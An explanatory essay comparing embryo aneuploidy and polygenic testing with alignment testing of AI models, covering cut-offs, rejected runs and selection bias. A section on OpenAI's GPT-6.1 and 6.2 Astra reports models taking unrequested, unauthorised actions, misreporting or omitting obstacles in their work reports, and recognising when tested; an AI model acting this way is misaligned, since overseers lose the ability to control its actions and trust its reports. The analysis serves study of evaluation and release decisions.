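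The other group that testing might help is women with repeated miscarriages, because aneuploidy causes so many of them. Three Chinese studies from 2026 disagree. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports births after 58% of cycles with testing and 38% without. The tested women had also produced more eggs, about 14 per cycle compared with fewer than 10, and the researchers did not adjust for that. More eggs usually mean more sound embryos, so the higher birth rate may not be due to the test.

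*Cumulative live birth following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 589 women with unexplained pregnancy losses from their first egg collection. Among all who started, 48.5% of the tested group and 47.4% of the untested group had a baby. Among those who reached a transfer and had no embryos left to try, the figures were 75.1% and 69.6%. Chance could explain both differences, and adjusting for differences between the patients did not show a benefit from testing. Miscarriage rates did not differ clearly either.

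Both studies compared testing with ordinary IVF, but some of these couples can conceive without any treatment. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss*, matched 71 fertile couples who chose IVF with testing to 71 who kept trying naturally. All had lost at least one aneuploid pregnancy. Within a year, 52% of the testing group had begun a pregnancy that led to a birth, compared with 82% of the others. After five years the groups were about level, at 94% and 87%. IVF with testing cost an average of ¥92,300 per couple, compared with ¥1,100 for trying naturally. The couples chose their own treatment, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. But IVF takes months, so couples who don't need it may lose time by starting it.

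ASRM's 2024 opinion against routine PGT-A still stands. ASRM considers the test's value in preventing miscarriage unclear and says the overall evidence is against routine use with donated eggs, which usually come from young women. It allows that PGT-A may help older women, especially those who still produce many eggs. Franco and colleagues report that ESHRE also advises against routine use. ASRM wants trials that assign women to groups at the start of a cycle, before anyone knows whether they will have embryos to test, and that count every birth. The STAR trial and the Chinese trial both assigned women only after they had blastocysts, so even their results per woman exclude patients who did not reach that stage.

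On this evidence, a woman of 29 with several good embryos has little to gain from the test beyond a lower risk of miscarriage, and she may lose a little. A woman of 40 with many embryos has more reason to use it. For a woman with only one embryo, the test can only rule that embryo out or leave it available for transfer.

### Rejected training runs

A developer who trains models until one passes an alignment test also has to pay for another training run after each rejection. Suppose each run has the same independent chance q of producing a model that passes, and let m be the average number of runs needed. The developer always needs one run, and with probability 1 − q the model fails and the search starts again, so m = 1 + (1 − q)m, which simplifies to m = 1/q.

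The pass rate depends on both the models and the test:

q = (share sound × specificity) + (share defective × (1 − sensitivity))

In MacDermott's example, with one sound model in ten and a test that is right 90% of the time, the pass rate is 0.09 + 0.09 = 18%, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average. An unlucky developer could need many more, since there is a 14% chance that the first ten all fail. A stricter test costs more, as these invented figures show:

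| | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 99% sensitivity, 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 18% | 5.9% |
| Average runs per release | 5.6 | 17 |
| Released models that are sound | 50% | 85% |
| Sound models rejected per release | 0.06 | 0.85 |

If a run costs $20 million, the stricter test raises the average cost from about $111 million to $339 million. If each run takes a month, the wait rises from under six months to nearly a year and a half. Training several models at once would save time but not money. The stricter test also discards almost one sound model for every model it passes. It may still be worthwhile, because it cuts the share of defective releases from 50% to 15%.

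The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the runs share a weakness. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its training method yields a passing model half the time or only 1% of the time. The expected number of runs to get a passing model is 51, the average of 2 and 100, whereas applying the formula to the average pass rate of about 25% gives only four. After ten failures, the developer can be almost certain that the pass rate is 1% and should change the method instead of trying an eleventh time. The failures alone can't show whether the models are bad or the test flags too many sound ones.

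A developer that reports only on its released models repeats the per-transfer mistake. "Nine of our ten released models behaved well" sounds equally good whether the company rejected two others or 200. The number of rejections shows how reliably the training works and what each release cost. It also helps outsiders judge how far to trust a pass, because it is a clue to the base rate of defects. If a test is right 90% of the time, a pass rate of 82% implies that one in ten of the models tested is defective, and a pass rate of 18% implies that nine in ten are.

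Clinics and AI developers differ in who bears the loss when sound candidates are discarded. A woman who never has an embryo transferred doesn't get the baby she came for, so births per woman is the figure that matters to her. If a developer trains ten models and releases none, the developer bears most of the loss, and the public may be no worse off than before. Public safety should therefore be measured by the behaviour of released models, which gives developers a reason to tolerate many more false positives than a clinic should.

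A developer can also usually make more candidates, either by training a new model on the same data or by post-training one network into a dozen variants for much less than the price of a dozen full runs. A patient who wants more embryos needs another egg collection, and she will be older by then. The main limits for a developer are computing power, money and time before release, and one short of all three may be tempted to lower the pass mark instead.

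## Unclear results and where to set the cut-off

Where to set the cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Fertility clinics have had to make this judgement for mosaic embryos, whose test results fall between normal and abnormal. At first, most clinics treated these embryos as failing the test, although many could have become healthy babies.

### From a reading to a label

Sequencing gives the average number of copies of each chromosome per cell in the biopsy. Two copies is normal. If a share s of the cells have one extra copy, the average is 2 + s, and if that share are missing a copy, it is 2 − s. An average of 2.3 copies of chromosome 16 therefore suggests that about 30% of the sampled cells have an extra one.

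The laboratory turns this number into a label by applying two cut-offs. *Degree of mosaicism in trophectoderm does not predict pregnancy potential* sets out the scheme recommended by the Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis International Society (PGDIS), a professional body for embryo testing:

| Apparent share of abnormal cells | Average copies if the error is a gain | Average copies if it is a loss | Label | Advice |
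|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | Under 2.2 | Over 1.8 | Euploid | Transfer freely |
| 20% to 80% | 2.2 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 | Mosaic | Transfer possible |
| Over 80% | Over 2.8 | Under 1.2 | Aneuploid | Do not transfer |

The lower cut-off comes from the limits of the equipment. The DNA is copied unevenly, so even a normal biopsy rarely reads exactly 2.0. In their 2026 report for PGDIS, Leigh and colleagues call anything under 20% noise and say the figure was never a measure of clinical significance.

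Small samples make the labels more arbitrary. In a biopsy of five cells, the true share of abnormal cells can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Since 20% and 80% are also the cut-offs, a little noise can decide the label. Laboratories also use different cut-offs. *Biopsy vs comprehensive embryo/blastocyst analysis* used 30% and 70%, which makes an embryo with a reading of 25% euploid instead of mosaic. An embryo with a reading of 75% becomes aneuploid, so one clinic might discard it when another would let the patient use it.

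Many embryos labelled mosaic are probably not mosaic. Leigh and colleagues say that laboratories often report intermediate readings in 8% to 12% of embryos, but that fewer than 5% of blastocyst biopsies probably come from true mosaics. They cite a review of retested embryos in which 57% of the "mosaic" ones were more likely to be entirely normal or entirely abnormal. They attribute the mislabelling to poor sample handling and software that smooths the data too aggressively.

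### How clinics began to transfer mosaic embryos

Until 2015, clinics mostly grouped mosaic embryos with aneuploid ones, according to *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Chromosomal Abnormalities*. That year Greco and colleagues reported on 18 women who had no euploid embryos and agreed to have a mosaic one transferred. Eight had clinically confirmed pregnancies and six gave birth at term, according to *Pregnancy and Neonatal Outcomes after Transfer of Mosaic Embryos*. Placental samples from all six pregnancies showed normal chromosomes. Most accounts call these the first such births, although *The 2019 PGDIS position statement on transfer of mosaic embryos*, a critique of the society's advice, notes that another team had published a report a few weeks earlier.

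Eighteen transfers are too few to establish the birth rate, which could have been anywhere from 13% to 59%. But the six healthy babies showed that clinics had been throwing away embryos that could have become children.

*Accuracy of preimplantation genetic screening (PGS) is compromised by degree of mosaicism* describes eight women who received embryos labelled aneuploid. Five of them had healthy babies. One of the five wanted a boy, and received a normal female embryo together with a male one that appeared to lack a copy of chromosome 21. She had a healthy boy, who must have come from the flagged embryo.

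PGDIS said in 2016 that clinics could consider transferring mosaic embryos, and repeated this in 2019 and 2022. Many clinics were slow to follow. *Pregnancy and Neonatal Outcomes after Transfer of Mosaic Embryos* describes an American survey to which 252 clinics replied. Of these, 91 received information about mosaicism from their laboratories, and fewer than half of those 91 had ever transferred a mosaic embryo.

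Meanwhile, researchers were collecting results from the clinics that did transfer mosaic embryos. The largest comparison in *The importance of standardizing criteria for PGT-A interpretation of blastocysts* covers 1,000 mosaic transfers and 5,561 euploid ones. Of the mosaic embryos, 37.0% led to a birth or a continuing pregnancy, compared with 52.3% of the euploid ones, and miscarriage was more than twice as common with mosaic embryos (20.4% against 8.6%). The review *Preimplantation Genetic Testing and Embryo Mosaicism* reports that the babies have mostly had normal chromosomes when doctors checked, though there were some exceptions and many gaps in the follow-up.

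Such comparisons probably make mosaic embryos look worse than they are. Doctors knew the labels and normally transferred euploid embryos first, so the women who received mosaic embryos often had no euploid ones available. These women may have been older or had more previous failures, and either could lower the birth rate regardless of the embryo's quality.

A much larger study removed this problem by having the laboratory hide the intermediate readings until after each transfer. Between February 2020 and October 2022, clinics across the United States transferred 9,828 embryos, one at a time, without anyone involved knowing which would have counted as mosaic. Tiegs and colleagues had used the same design for aneuploid embryos, with about a twentieth as many transfers.

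| | Euploid | Intermediate or mosaic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors knew the label: birth or continuing pregnancy | 52.3% | 37.0% | 15.3 points |
| Doctors did not know: live birth | 60.0% | 53.2% | 6.8 points |

The gap shrank by more than half. The two studies also used different laboratories and slightly different outcomes, so hiding the label may not explain all of the change. Most of the remaining gap came from a small group of embryos with high readings, whose odds of a birth were 39% lower than those of euploid embryos. Miscarriage rates and newborn health were similar in all groups.

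The researchers also tested whether intermediate readings helped predict which embryos would lead to a birth. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen embryo that led to a birth than to one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction. Models based on ordinary facts about the patient and the embryo had an AUC of about 0.55, and adding the readings made no real difference. The researchers concluded that laboratories like theirs shouldn't report these readings or use them to choose embryos.

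That goes a little further than the evidence. AUC is an insensitive measure for a marker found in only about 15% of embryos. Even with a real difference in birth rates, 60.0% against 53.2%, predicting births only from whether the reading was intermediate would give an AUC of about 0.52. A patient with two embryos that are otherwise alike could still sensibly use the euploid one first, but she should not discard the other. More than 1,400 of the transferred embryos had intermediate readings, and they led to more than 750 births.

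### Ranking instead of discarding

If a clinic uses a test only to decide the order of transfers, a false positive can make the patient wait longer, but if the clinic discards flagged embryos, the same mistake can deprive her of a child. For this reason, *Novel embryo selection strategies* (2023) argues that clinics may use unproven tests to rank embryos but not to discard them.

Its main example is a test that a large clinic in the Australian state of Victoria introduced in 2019. The test used DNA that embryos had shed into the fluid around them, so it needed no biopsy. In the year to June 2020, the clinic's laboratory passed 284 of 977 embryos tested this way (29.1%), compared with 313 of 568 tested by biopsy (55.1%). In the previous year, the fluid-test group had 36 babies per 100 patients, compared with 48 in the biopsy group. The clinic appears to have discarded the flagged embryos in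 both groups, and former patients have brought a class action.

The patients in the two groups may have differed, so the birth rates are weak evidence, but the pass rates are stronger evidence. According to the article's calculations, comparing 55 embryos per group would have been enough to reveal a difference this large. The article also says the clinic should have frozen the flagged embryos at its own expense, so that patients could retest or use them once the problem became known.

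Ranking embryos also has a drawback. In Scriven's simulation, transferring flagged embryos last instead of discarding them lost no births but led to more miscarriages. A compromise is to exclude only the embryos that appear aneuploid throughout and keep the mosaic ones in the ranking.

Modelling from 2022 supports that compromise. It assumed that a woman would transfer every suitable embryo, one at a time, until she had a baby. Excluding embryos with intermediate readings reduced her chance of ever having a baby, unless she had many embryos. The women with that many embryos were all 40 or younger, and they had the least to gain from testing because they were less likely to miscarry. Excluding only uniformly aneuploid embryos avoided this problem, reduced miscarriages at every age and could be cost-effective for women over 40.

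Discarding a usable embryo by mistake does more harm when a woman has few of them. Suppose each usable embryo has a 55% chance of becoming a baby. A woman with two has an 80% chance of at least one baby, and discarding one lowers this to 55%. A woman with eight has a 99.8% chance, and discarding one lowers it to 99.6%. The drop is over 100 times larger for the first woman.

### Working out the cut-off

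Ranking can't settle the decision when only one candidate is left. Patients with one remaining embryo have to decide whether to transfer it, and a developer with one finished model has to release it or hold it back. The choice depends on three quantities: p, the chance that the candidate is defective, given its test result and everything else known about it; D, the loss from discarding a sound candidate; and M, the extra loss from accepting a defective candidate instead of rejecting it.

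Discarding is a mistake only if the candidate is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Accepting is a mistake only if the candidate is defective, so its expected loss is p × M. Discarding is therefore better when

p × M > (1 − p) × D

Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (D + M) > D. The rule is to reject the candidate when

p > D ÷ (D + M)

| Loss from accepting a defective candidate (M) | Reject if the chance of a defect is above |
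|---|---|
| One tenth of D | 91% |
| Equal to D | 50% |
| 10 times D | 9% |
| 100 times D | 1% |
| 1,000 times D | 0.1% |

If accepting a defective candidate is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the rule is to reject any candidate that is more likely defective than sound. If accepting a defective one is 1,000 times worse, the cut-off is a 1 ÷ 1,001 chance of being defective, or about 0.1%, so a candidate with a 99% chance of being sound should still be rejected.

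A patient can use the same rule. If she thinks that losing an embryo that could have become her child is ten times as bad as a failed transfer, she should discard an embryo only if it is more than 91% likely to be defective. In the earlier example, where the test had 90% sensitivity and specificity and 40 of 100 embryos were defective, 86% of flagged embryos were defective, so she should keep a flagged embryo. But in the study by Tiegs and colleagues, at least 94% of the whole-chromosome aneuploid results were probably right, so she should discard an embryo with that result. A patient who dreads miscarriage more could reasonably set a lower cut-off with the same evidence.

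The rule applies to the chance that an embryo is defective, which depends on the patient as well as the test reading. Suppose a certain reading is three times as common among defective embryos as among sound ones. If 10% of a young woman's embryos are defective, the odds of a defect are 1 to 9 before the test and 3 to 9 after it, which is a 25% chance. If 60% of an older woman's embryos are defective, the odds are 6 to 4 before the test and 18 to 4 after it, which is an 82% chance. If keeping a defective embryo and discarding a sound one are equally bad, the first woman should keep the embryo and the second should discard it, even though they have the same test result. Using a fixed cut-off reading of 20% or 80% for every patient ignores this difference in risk.

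### When a miss could harm many people

An embryo with a missed aneuploidy usually fails to implant or miscarries. Leigh and colleagues cite a series in which 80% of aneuploid embryos never implanted and all 14 that implanted miscarried. Occasionally a child is born with Down syndrome or a more severe condition. A prenatal blood test gives doctors another chance to find the common aneuploidies, and a normal result is right more than 99.96% of the time. The loss can be terrible, but it affects one family, who chose the transfer and could weigh the risk themselves.

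A missed fault in a powerful AI model could harm many people who had no part in the decision. Some of that harm might be irreversible, for example if the model helped someone release a dangerous virus. Nobody can estimate M reliably in such a case, but 1,000 times D isn't unreasonable.

At that ratio even an excellent test isn't good enough. Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and one model in ten is defective. Of 100,000 models, 100 defective ones and 89,100 sound ones pass. A passing model then has about a 0.11% chance of being defective. This is just above the cut-off of 0.1%, so the developer should reject every model, even those that pass. To show from experience that the chance was below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 passing models with no defects, by the rule of three. The developer would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model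 works, or some way to limit the damage a defective model could do.

The cut-off also depends on who sets it. If releasing a faulty model would do 1,000 units of harm, only 10 of them to its developer, and holding back a sound model would do 1 unit of harm, all to the developer, then the developer's own interests favour release unless the chance that the model is faulty exceeds about 9%. Counting the harm to everyone, the cut-off would be about 0.1%. A developer could therefore estimate every probability honestly and still release a model that the public would want it to reject.

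Worley makes the best-known argument for a strict cut-off, though it is about research programmes instead of finished models. Worley assumes that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and that the outcome will probably be either very good or catastrophic. Rejecting a good approach would then only delay the benefits of AGI, while trusting a bad one could do astronomically more harm, so Worley prefers the first mistake, all else equal.

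Worley applies this to the question of whether moral facts exist. If developers build an AGI on the assumption that moral facts exist, and there are none, the system might adopt a false rule and override what people want. For example, suppose Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake. A system that treats the Golden Rule as a fact might conclude that, because she would deny cake to others, she does not want any herself. A system that stays undecided can still look for moral facts without depending on them. This approach might take longer to get right, but Worley recommends it because it removes one way to fail.

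The argument implies which way to move the cut-off, but not how far. If M is vastly larger than D, the cut-off is practically zero, and researchers should reject every approach they can't prove safe. But Worley also assumes that AGI will be built. If careful researchers reject everything, whoever eventually builds AGI will use an approach those researchers rejected, or no safety approach at all.

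A rival principle is to err in both directions, which means choosing a point on a scale that has some chance of being too far and some chance of not being far enough. Suppose a traveller is deciding when to leave for the station, and missing the train is as bad as waiting for 100 minutes. Arriving six minutes early leaves a 3% chance of missing it, so the expected loss is 6 + 3 = 9 minutes. Arriving seven minutes early leaves a 2% chance, which also gives 9, and eight minutes early leaves 1.5%, which gives 9.5. The best choice is therefore to arrive six or seven minutes early and occasionally miss a train, and a traveller who never misses one is probably spending too much time at stations.

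By the same reasoning, a developer that has never rejected a sound model probably has too low a bar, and one that refuses every risk has too high a bar. The principle allows a developer to reject 50 sound models for each defective one it releases, if releasing a defective model is that much worse than rejecting a sound one. It doesn't apply when the best choice is at the end of the scale, as with armed robberies, where the best number is zero. A record of past decisions is also useful only if it is long enough to contain both kinds of mistake. A developer can adjust its cut-off after a few releases that flatter users too much, but it can't rely on catastrophes to show it where the cut-off should be.

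Delay can also do more harm than Worley allows. If a sound model would have helped researchers to find a treatment sooner, D includes the harm to people who needed it. Rivals also affect the cut-off, because M is only the extra harm from accepting a defective model. Suppose M would be 1,000 times D if no one else were building AI, but there is a 90% chance that a less careful company will soon cause the same harm anyway. M then falls to 100 times D, and the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 1%.

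This argument is dangerous because every company can use it about every other. Each might release a model that it would have held back if it had trusted the rest to do the same. Agreeing on a common cut-off would remove that excuse. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but adds that consensus could be hard to reach. OpenAI later proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary of the proposal, reports the company's view that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its rivals. The proposal does not say exactly where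 the first limit would be.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind that same month. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns about internal tests. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests showed the model might do things users had not asked for and then misreport its actions.

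By holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI went without what it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The fault was closely related to that improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence makes a model more useful, but it also makes the model more likely to get past obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

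The tests apparently showed the misconduct directly, so the flag was correct in that the model did have the fault. But OpenAI can't check how often the model would have misbehaved in ordinary use, or how much damage it would have done, because the public never used it.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary of the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Leaving out obstacles is similar to, but milder than, the inaccurate reporting that was one of the reasons OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. An outsider would need to see all three models' scores on the same tests to judge whether the new model was clearly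 better than GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI had moved its cut-off.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks that GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned and that a similar score for a stronger model means developers are losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The cut-off formula supports the point about stronger models. If a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, M rises, and the acceptable chance of a defect falls unless D rises as fast. The same failure rate may therefore be acceptable in one model and too high in its successor, which a developer will miss if it asks only whether the new model is as safe as the last one.

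### Is limited release a mosaic category for AI?

A developer with a doubtful model can release it to a few customers, or restrict what it can do, and watch closely, instead of releasing it to everyone or shelving it. This looks like the clinic's decision to keep a mosaic embryo in reserve, and the formula shows why it might make sense. Suppose M is 1,000 times D for a full release, and the harm is proportional to the number of users. Releasing the model to 1% of users reduces M to 10 times D, if D, the loss from holding the model back, stays the same. The highest acceptable chance of a defect then rises from 0.1% to 9%.

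Limited release also provides information, because the developer can count failures in real conversations before more people use the model. A clinic can't try out a mosaic embryo on a small scale first. It can only transfer the embryo, usually after the better ones have failed, and offer the patient prenatal tests.

The calculation fails if the harm doesn't depend on the number of users. A single copy with internet access might break into another company's computers, and a single customer might misuse a model that can design a weapon. Restricting the number of users does little in such cases, so the developer would also have to restrict the model's access and abilities.

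Limited releases so far have mostly been made for reasons other than an unclear result on an alignment test. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government, concerned about security, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside group's early access to test GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks, starting on 26 October, about three weeks before the public could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes moving its models from research in a closed environment to monitored use inside the company and then to public release.

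These are stages that a promising model goes through, whatever its score. A true counterpart of the mosaic category would need two pass marks, set in advance. The developer would release models above the upper mark to everyone, release those between the marks to a restricted group, and withhold those below the lower mark. The developer would also have to say what would move a model out of the middle group, or commercial pressure could turn every limited release into a full one.

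The developer would then have to check whether the middle group deserved separate treatment. Embryo laboratories reported mosaic results for years before a large blinded study found that they added little to the prediction of a birth. A middling alignment score could likewise come from a noisy scorer or a few badly written scenarios. Developers could find out by comparing the scores with how the models later behaved, and by repeating the test several times on each model to see how many stayed in the same group.

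## Picking the highest scorer from many candidates

A pass mark applies to each candidate separately, so the chance that a passing embryo or model is sound depends on the test and the base rate, and testing more candidates doesn't change it. If several pass, the obvious choice is the one with the highest score. Each extra candidate tends to raise that top score, but only part of the rise reflects a better candidate.

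### How much better is the best of ten?

Suppose the scores and the trait that matters both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let r be the correlation between score and trait among the candidates, and let σ be the standard deviation of the trait among them, a measure of how much they truly differ. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean is, on average, r × z standard deviations above the mean on the trait. If eₙ is the average height of the top score among n candidates, again in standard deviations, then

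expected gain = r × σ × eₙ

With a correlation of 0.3 and ten candidates, the gain is 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations of the trait.

| Candidates | eₙ | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates because each new one has to beat all the earlier ones. The eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring highest, and if it does, its lead is usually small. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, but doubling it by adding candidates would mean going from ten to almost 600. A better test is therefore usually worth more than extra candidates, except when there are very few to start with, since even a perfect test provides no gain when there is only one candidate.

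### Why the winner disappoints

Even if a test is unbiased for each candidate taken alone, the winning score is too high on average, because most winners are partly good and partly lucky. This is called the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a textbook example in which all the options are equally good. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and about two with thirty.

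The curse weakens when the options truly differ, because the highest scorer is then more likely to be the best one. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the effect in 2006, simulated a choice among three options. The average disappointment fell from 0.85 when the options were identical to 0.54 when their true values were one error standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they were three standard deviations apart. These figures come from a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007), to their original paper, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

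The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average:

adjusted score = mean + w × (score − mean)

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

For example, suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model and the average score is 60. The standard deviation is 4 points for the variants' true quality and 3 points for the test's errors, so it is 5 points for the scores (because 4² + 3² = 5²). The top score will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 60 + 1.54 × 5 = 67.7. Here w is 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64, and the adjusted score is 60 + 0.64 × 7.7 = 64.9. The winner is therefore about 5 points better than average, although its score is nearly 8 points above average. With 100 variants, the top score averages 72.5 and the true value 68.0, so both the gain and the exaggeration are larger.

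If every candidate has had the same test, shrinking the scores changes how good the developer should expect the winner to be, but not which candidate wins. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one variant scores 68 on the test above, and another scores 75 on a shorter test with an error standard deviation of 8. The first score shrinks to 65.1. For the second, w is only 0.2, so it shrinks to 63 and ranks lower. *Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies this to AI systems that choose between plans. If a system can estimate the value of ten plans accurately and of ten others only roughly, picking the highest estimate favours the roughly estimated plans.

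The correction depends on how much of the spread in scores is noise. Nobody observes true quality directly, so the developer has to estimate this, for instance by testing the same model twice. Shrinking also can't remove an error that all the candidates share, because that error shifts the average too. And a model from a new training method may deserve its outlying score, so shrinking it towards the old models' average could underrate the model. Still, Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a version of the method reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, and still worked when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

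### Choosing embryos by polygenic score

To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with a trait. They then count an embryo's copies of each variant, multiply each count by that variant's estimated effect and add up the results. A clinic can rank sibling embryos by this score.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults. The height score explained 24.3% of the variation in height (a correlation of 0.49), and the IQ score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ (a correlation of 0.21). Choosing the top scorer of five embryos gained about 2.5 cm or 2.5 IQ points, and choosing from ten gained about 3 cm or 3 IQ points.

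The formula gives nearly the same answer after one adjustment. Siblings inherit from the same two parents, so their scores have half the population variance and 0.71 times the standard deviation. For height, with a population standard deviation of 6 cm, ten embryos give 0.49 × 6 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 3.2 cm. Karavani and colleagues say that 1,000 embryos would gain only about 1.7 times as much as ten. They use an approximation in which the gain rises with the square root of log n. The exact values of eₙ give 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for 100 times as many embryos.

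A couple also can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children, averaging nearly ten children each. The child with the highest height score was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 others that child was shorter than the family average.

*Questions and answers on our paper*, a summary by the same researchers, gives a second reason why scores often predict less well among siblings. Among strangers, a score can do well partly by picking up ancestry, or the parents' genes, which affect the home the parents provide. Siblings share their ancestry and their parents, so this doesn't help tell them apart. A correlation measured among strangers may therefore be too optimistic, so a company that sells embryo selection needs to test its scores on siblings.

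Selection gains less when some embryos never become babies. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 60% chance of leading to a birth, and the clinic works down the ranking until one succeeds. The embryo that becomes a baby will average 0.79 standard deviations above the mean score, instead of the 1.16 expected if the first choice always worked. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) includes further losses, such as abnormal embryos and freezing damage. Selecting among ten embryos with the best score then available would gain about 3 IQ points in theory, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points in models of two real groups of IVF patients.

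Branwen considers the number of embryos the tightest limit, because the best of three is never much above average, however well the clinic can identify it. Improving the test first still makes sense for now. One collection yields a limited number of eggs, and hundreds of embryos would require a way of making eggs in the laboratory, which no one has yet developed.

### What the companies claim

In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score, and Orchid entered the market in 2023. Both sold predictions of disease. In 2025 Nucleus began offering predictions of traits such as height and IQ, and Herasight followed with its own IQ predictions. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Herasight's calculator showed a gain of 5.9 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and up to 9 from choosing among twenty.

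By the formula, picking the highest scorer of five embryos would gain the claimed 5.9 points only if the score's correlation with IQ were about 0.48. The score would then explain about 23% of the variation in IQ, more than five times as much as the 2019 score did.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, gives a lower maximum gain. It uses a large sibling study's estimate that common variants account for at most 14% of the variation in IQ, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. By the same formula, choosing among five could gain at most about 4.6 points. The critic adds that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

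Herasight's claim of 5.9 points is above that ceiling, but the ceiling is uncertain. Branwen puts the share at more than 33%, based on studies of unrelated people, which would allow about 7 points from five embryos. Rare variants might add more. Herasight's figure is therefore possible, but it would need strong evidence from siblings. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, Herasight found no significant loss of accuracy within families for 16 of its 17 disease scores and planned to publish more about its trait scores.

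The companies also dispute each other's figures. Herasight accused Nucleus of inflating its accuracy. The leading published score for ADHD uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1% of the variation, while Nucleus's figures implied that its score explained 3% to 6% with only 12 variants. Genomic Prediction's scores seemed to lose about a quarter of their effect within families, but its website gave the unadjusted figures. The post's author had used Herasight's and Orchid's products, began writing at Herasight's request, and warns that the post probably favours Herasight's point of view.

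For diseases, the benefit of selection depends heavily on whether a clinic uses a cut-off or picks the best score. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. According to the critical post's summary of this and related work, excluding only high-risk embryos lowers a child's relative risk by less than 10%, while choosing the lowest-risk embryo can lower it by nearly half with some scores. Excluding only the extremes leaves most of the risk because few embryos have extreme scores, and neither do most people who develop a common disease.

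A large relative reduction in the number of people with a diagnosis can reflect only a small change in health. The critic simulated selection against obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) above 40. Choosing from ten embryos lowered the average BMI by only about one point but cut the number of obese people by almost 45%, because most of them were just above the threshold. Someone whose BMI falls from 41 to 40 no longer counts as obese but still has nearly all the same health problems. Cancer is different because a person either has a tumour or doesn't, so a small shift in underlying risk could prevent the whole illness.

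Parents usually care about more than one trait. If they weigh T unrelated traits equally, the gain in each falls by a factor of √T. With four traits, each gains half as much as it would if selected alone, though the four gains add up to twice the gain from selecting for one trait. Some traits also conflict. Karavani and colleagues warn that selecting for IQ would slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia. The Astral Codex Ten post replies that parents don't regret having a clever child for that reason, and that most genetic correlations between diseases are helpful or close to zero.

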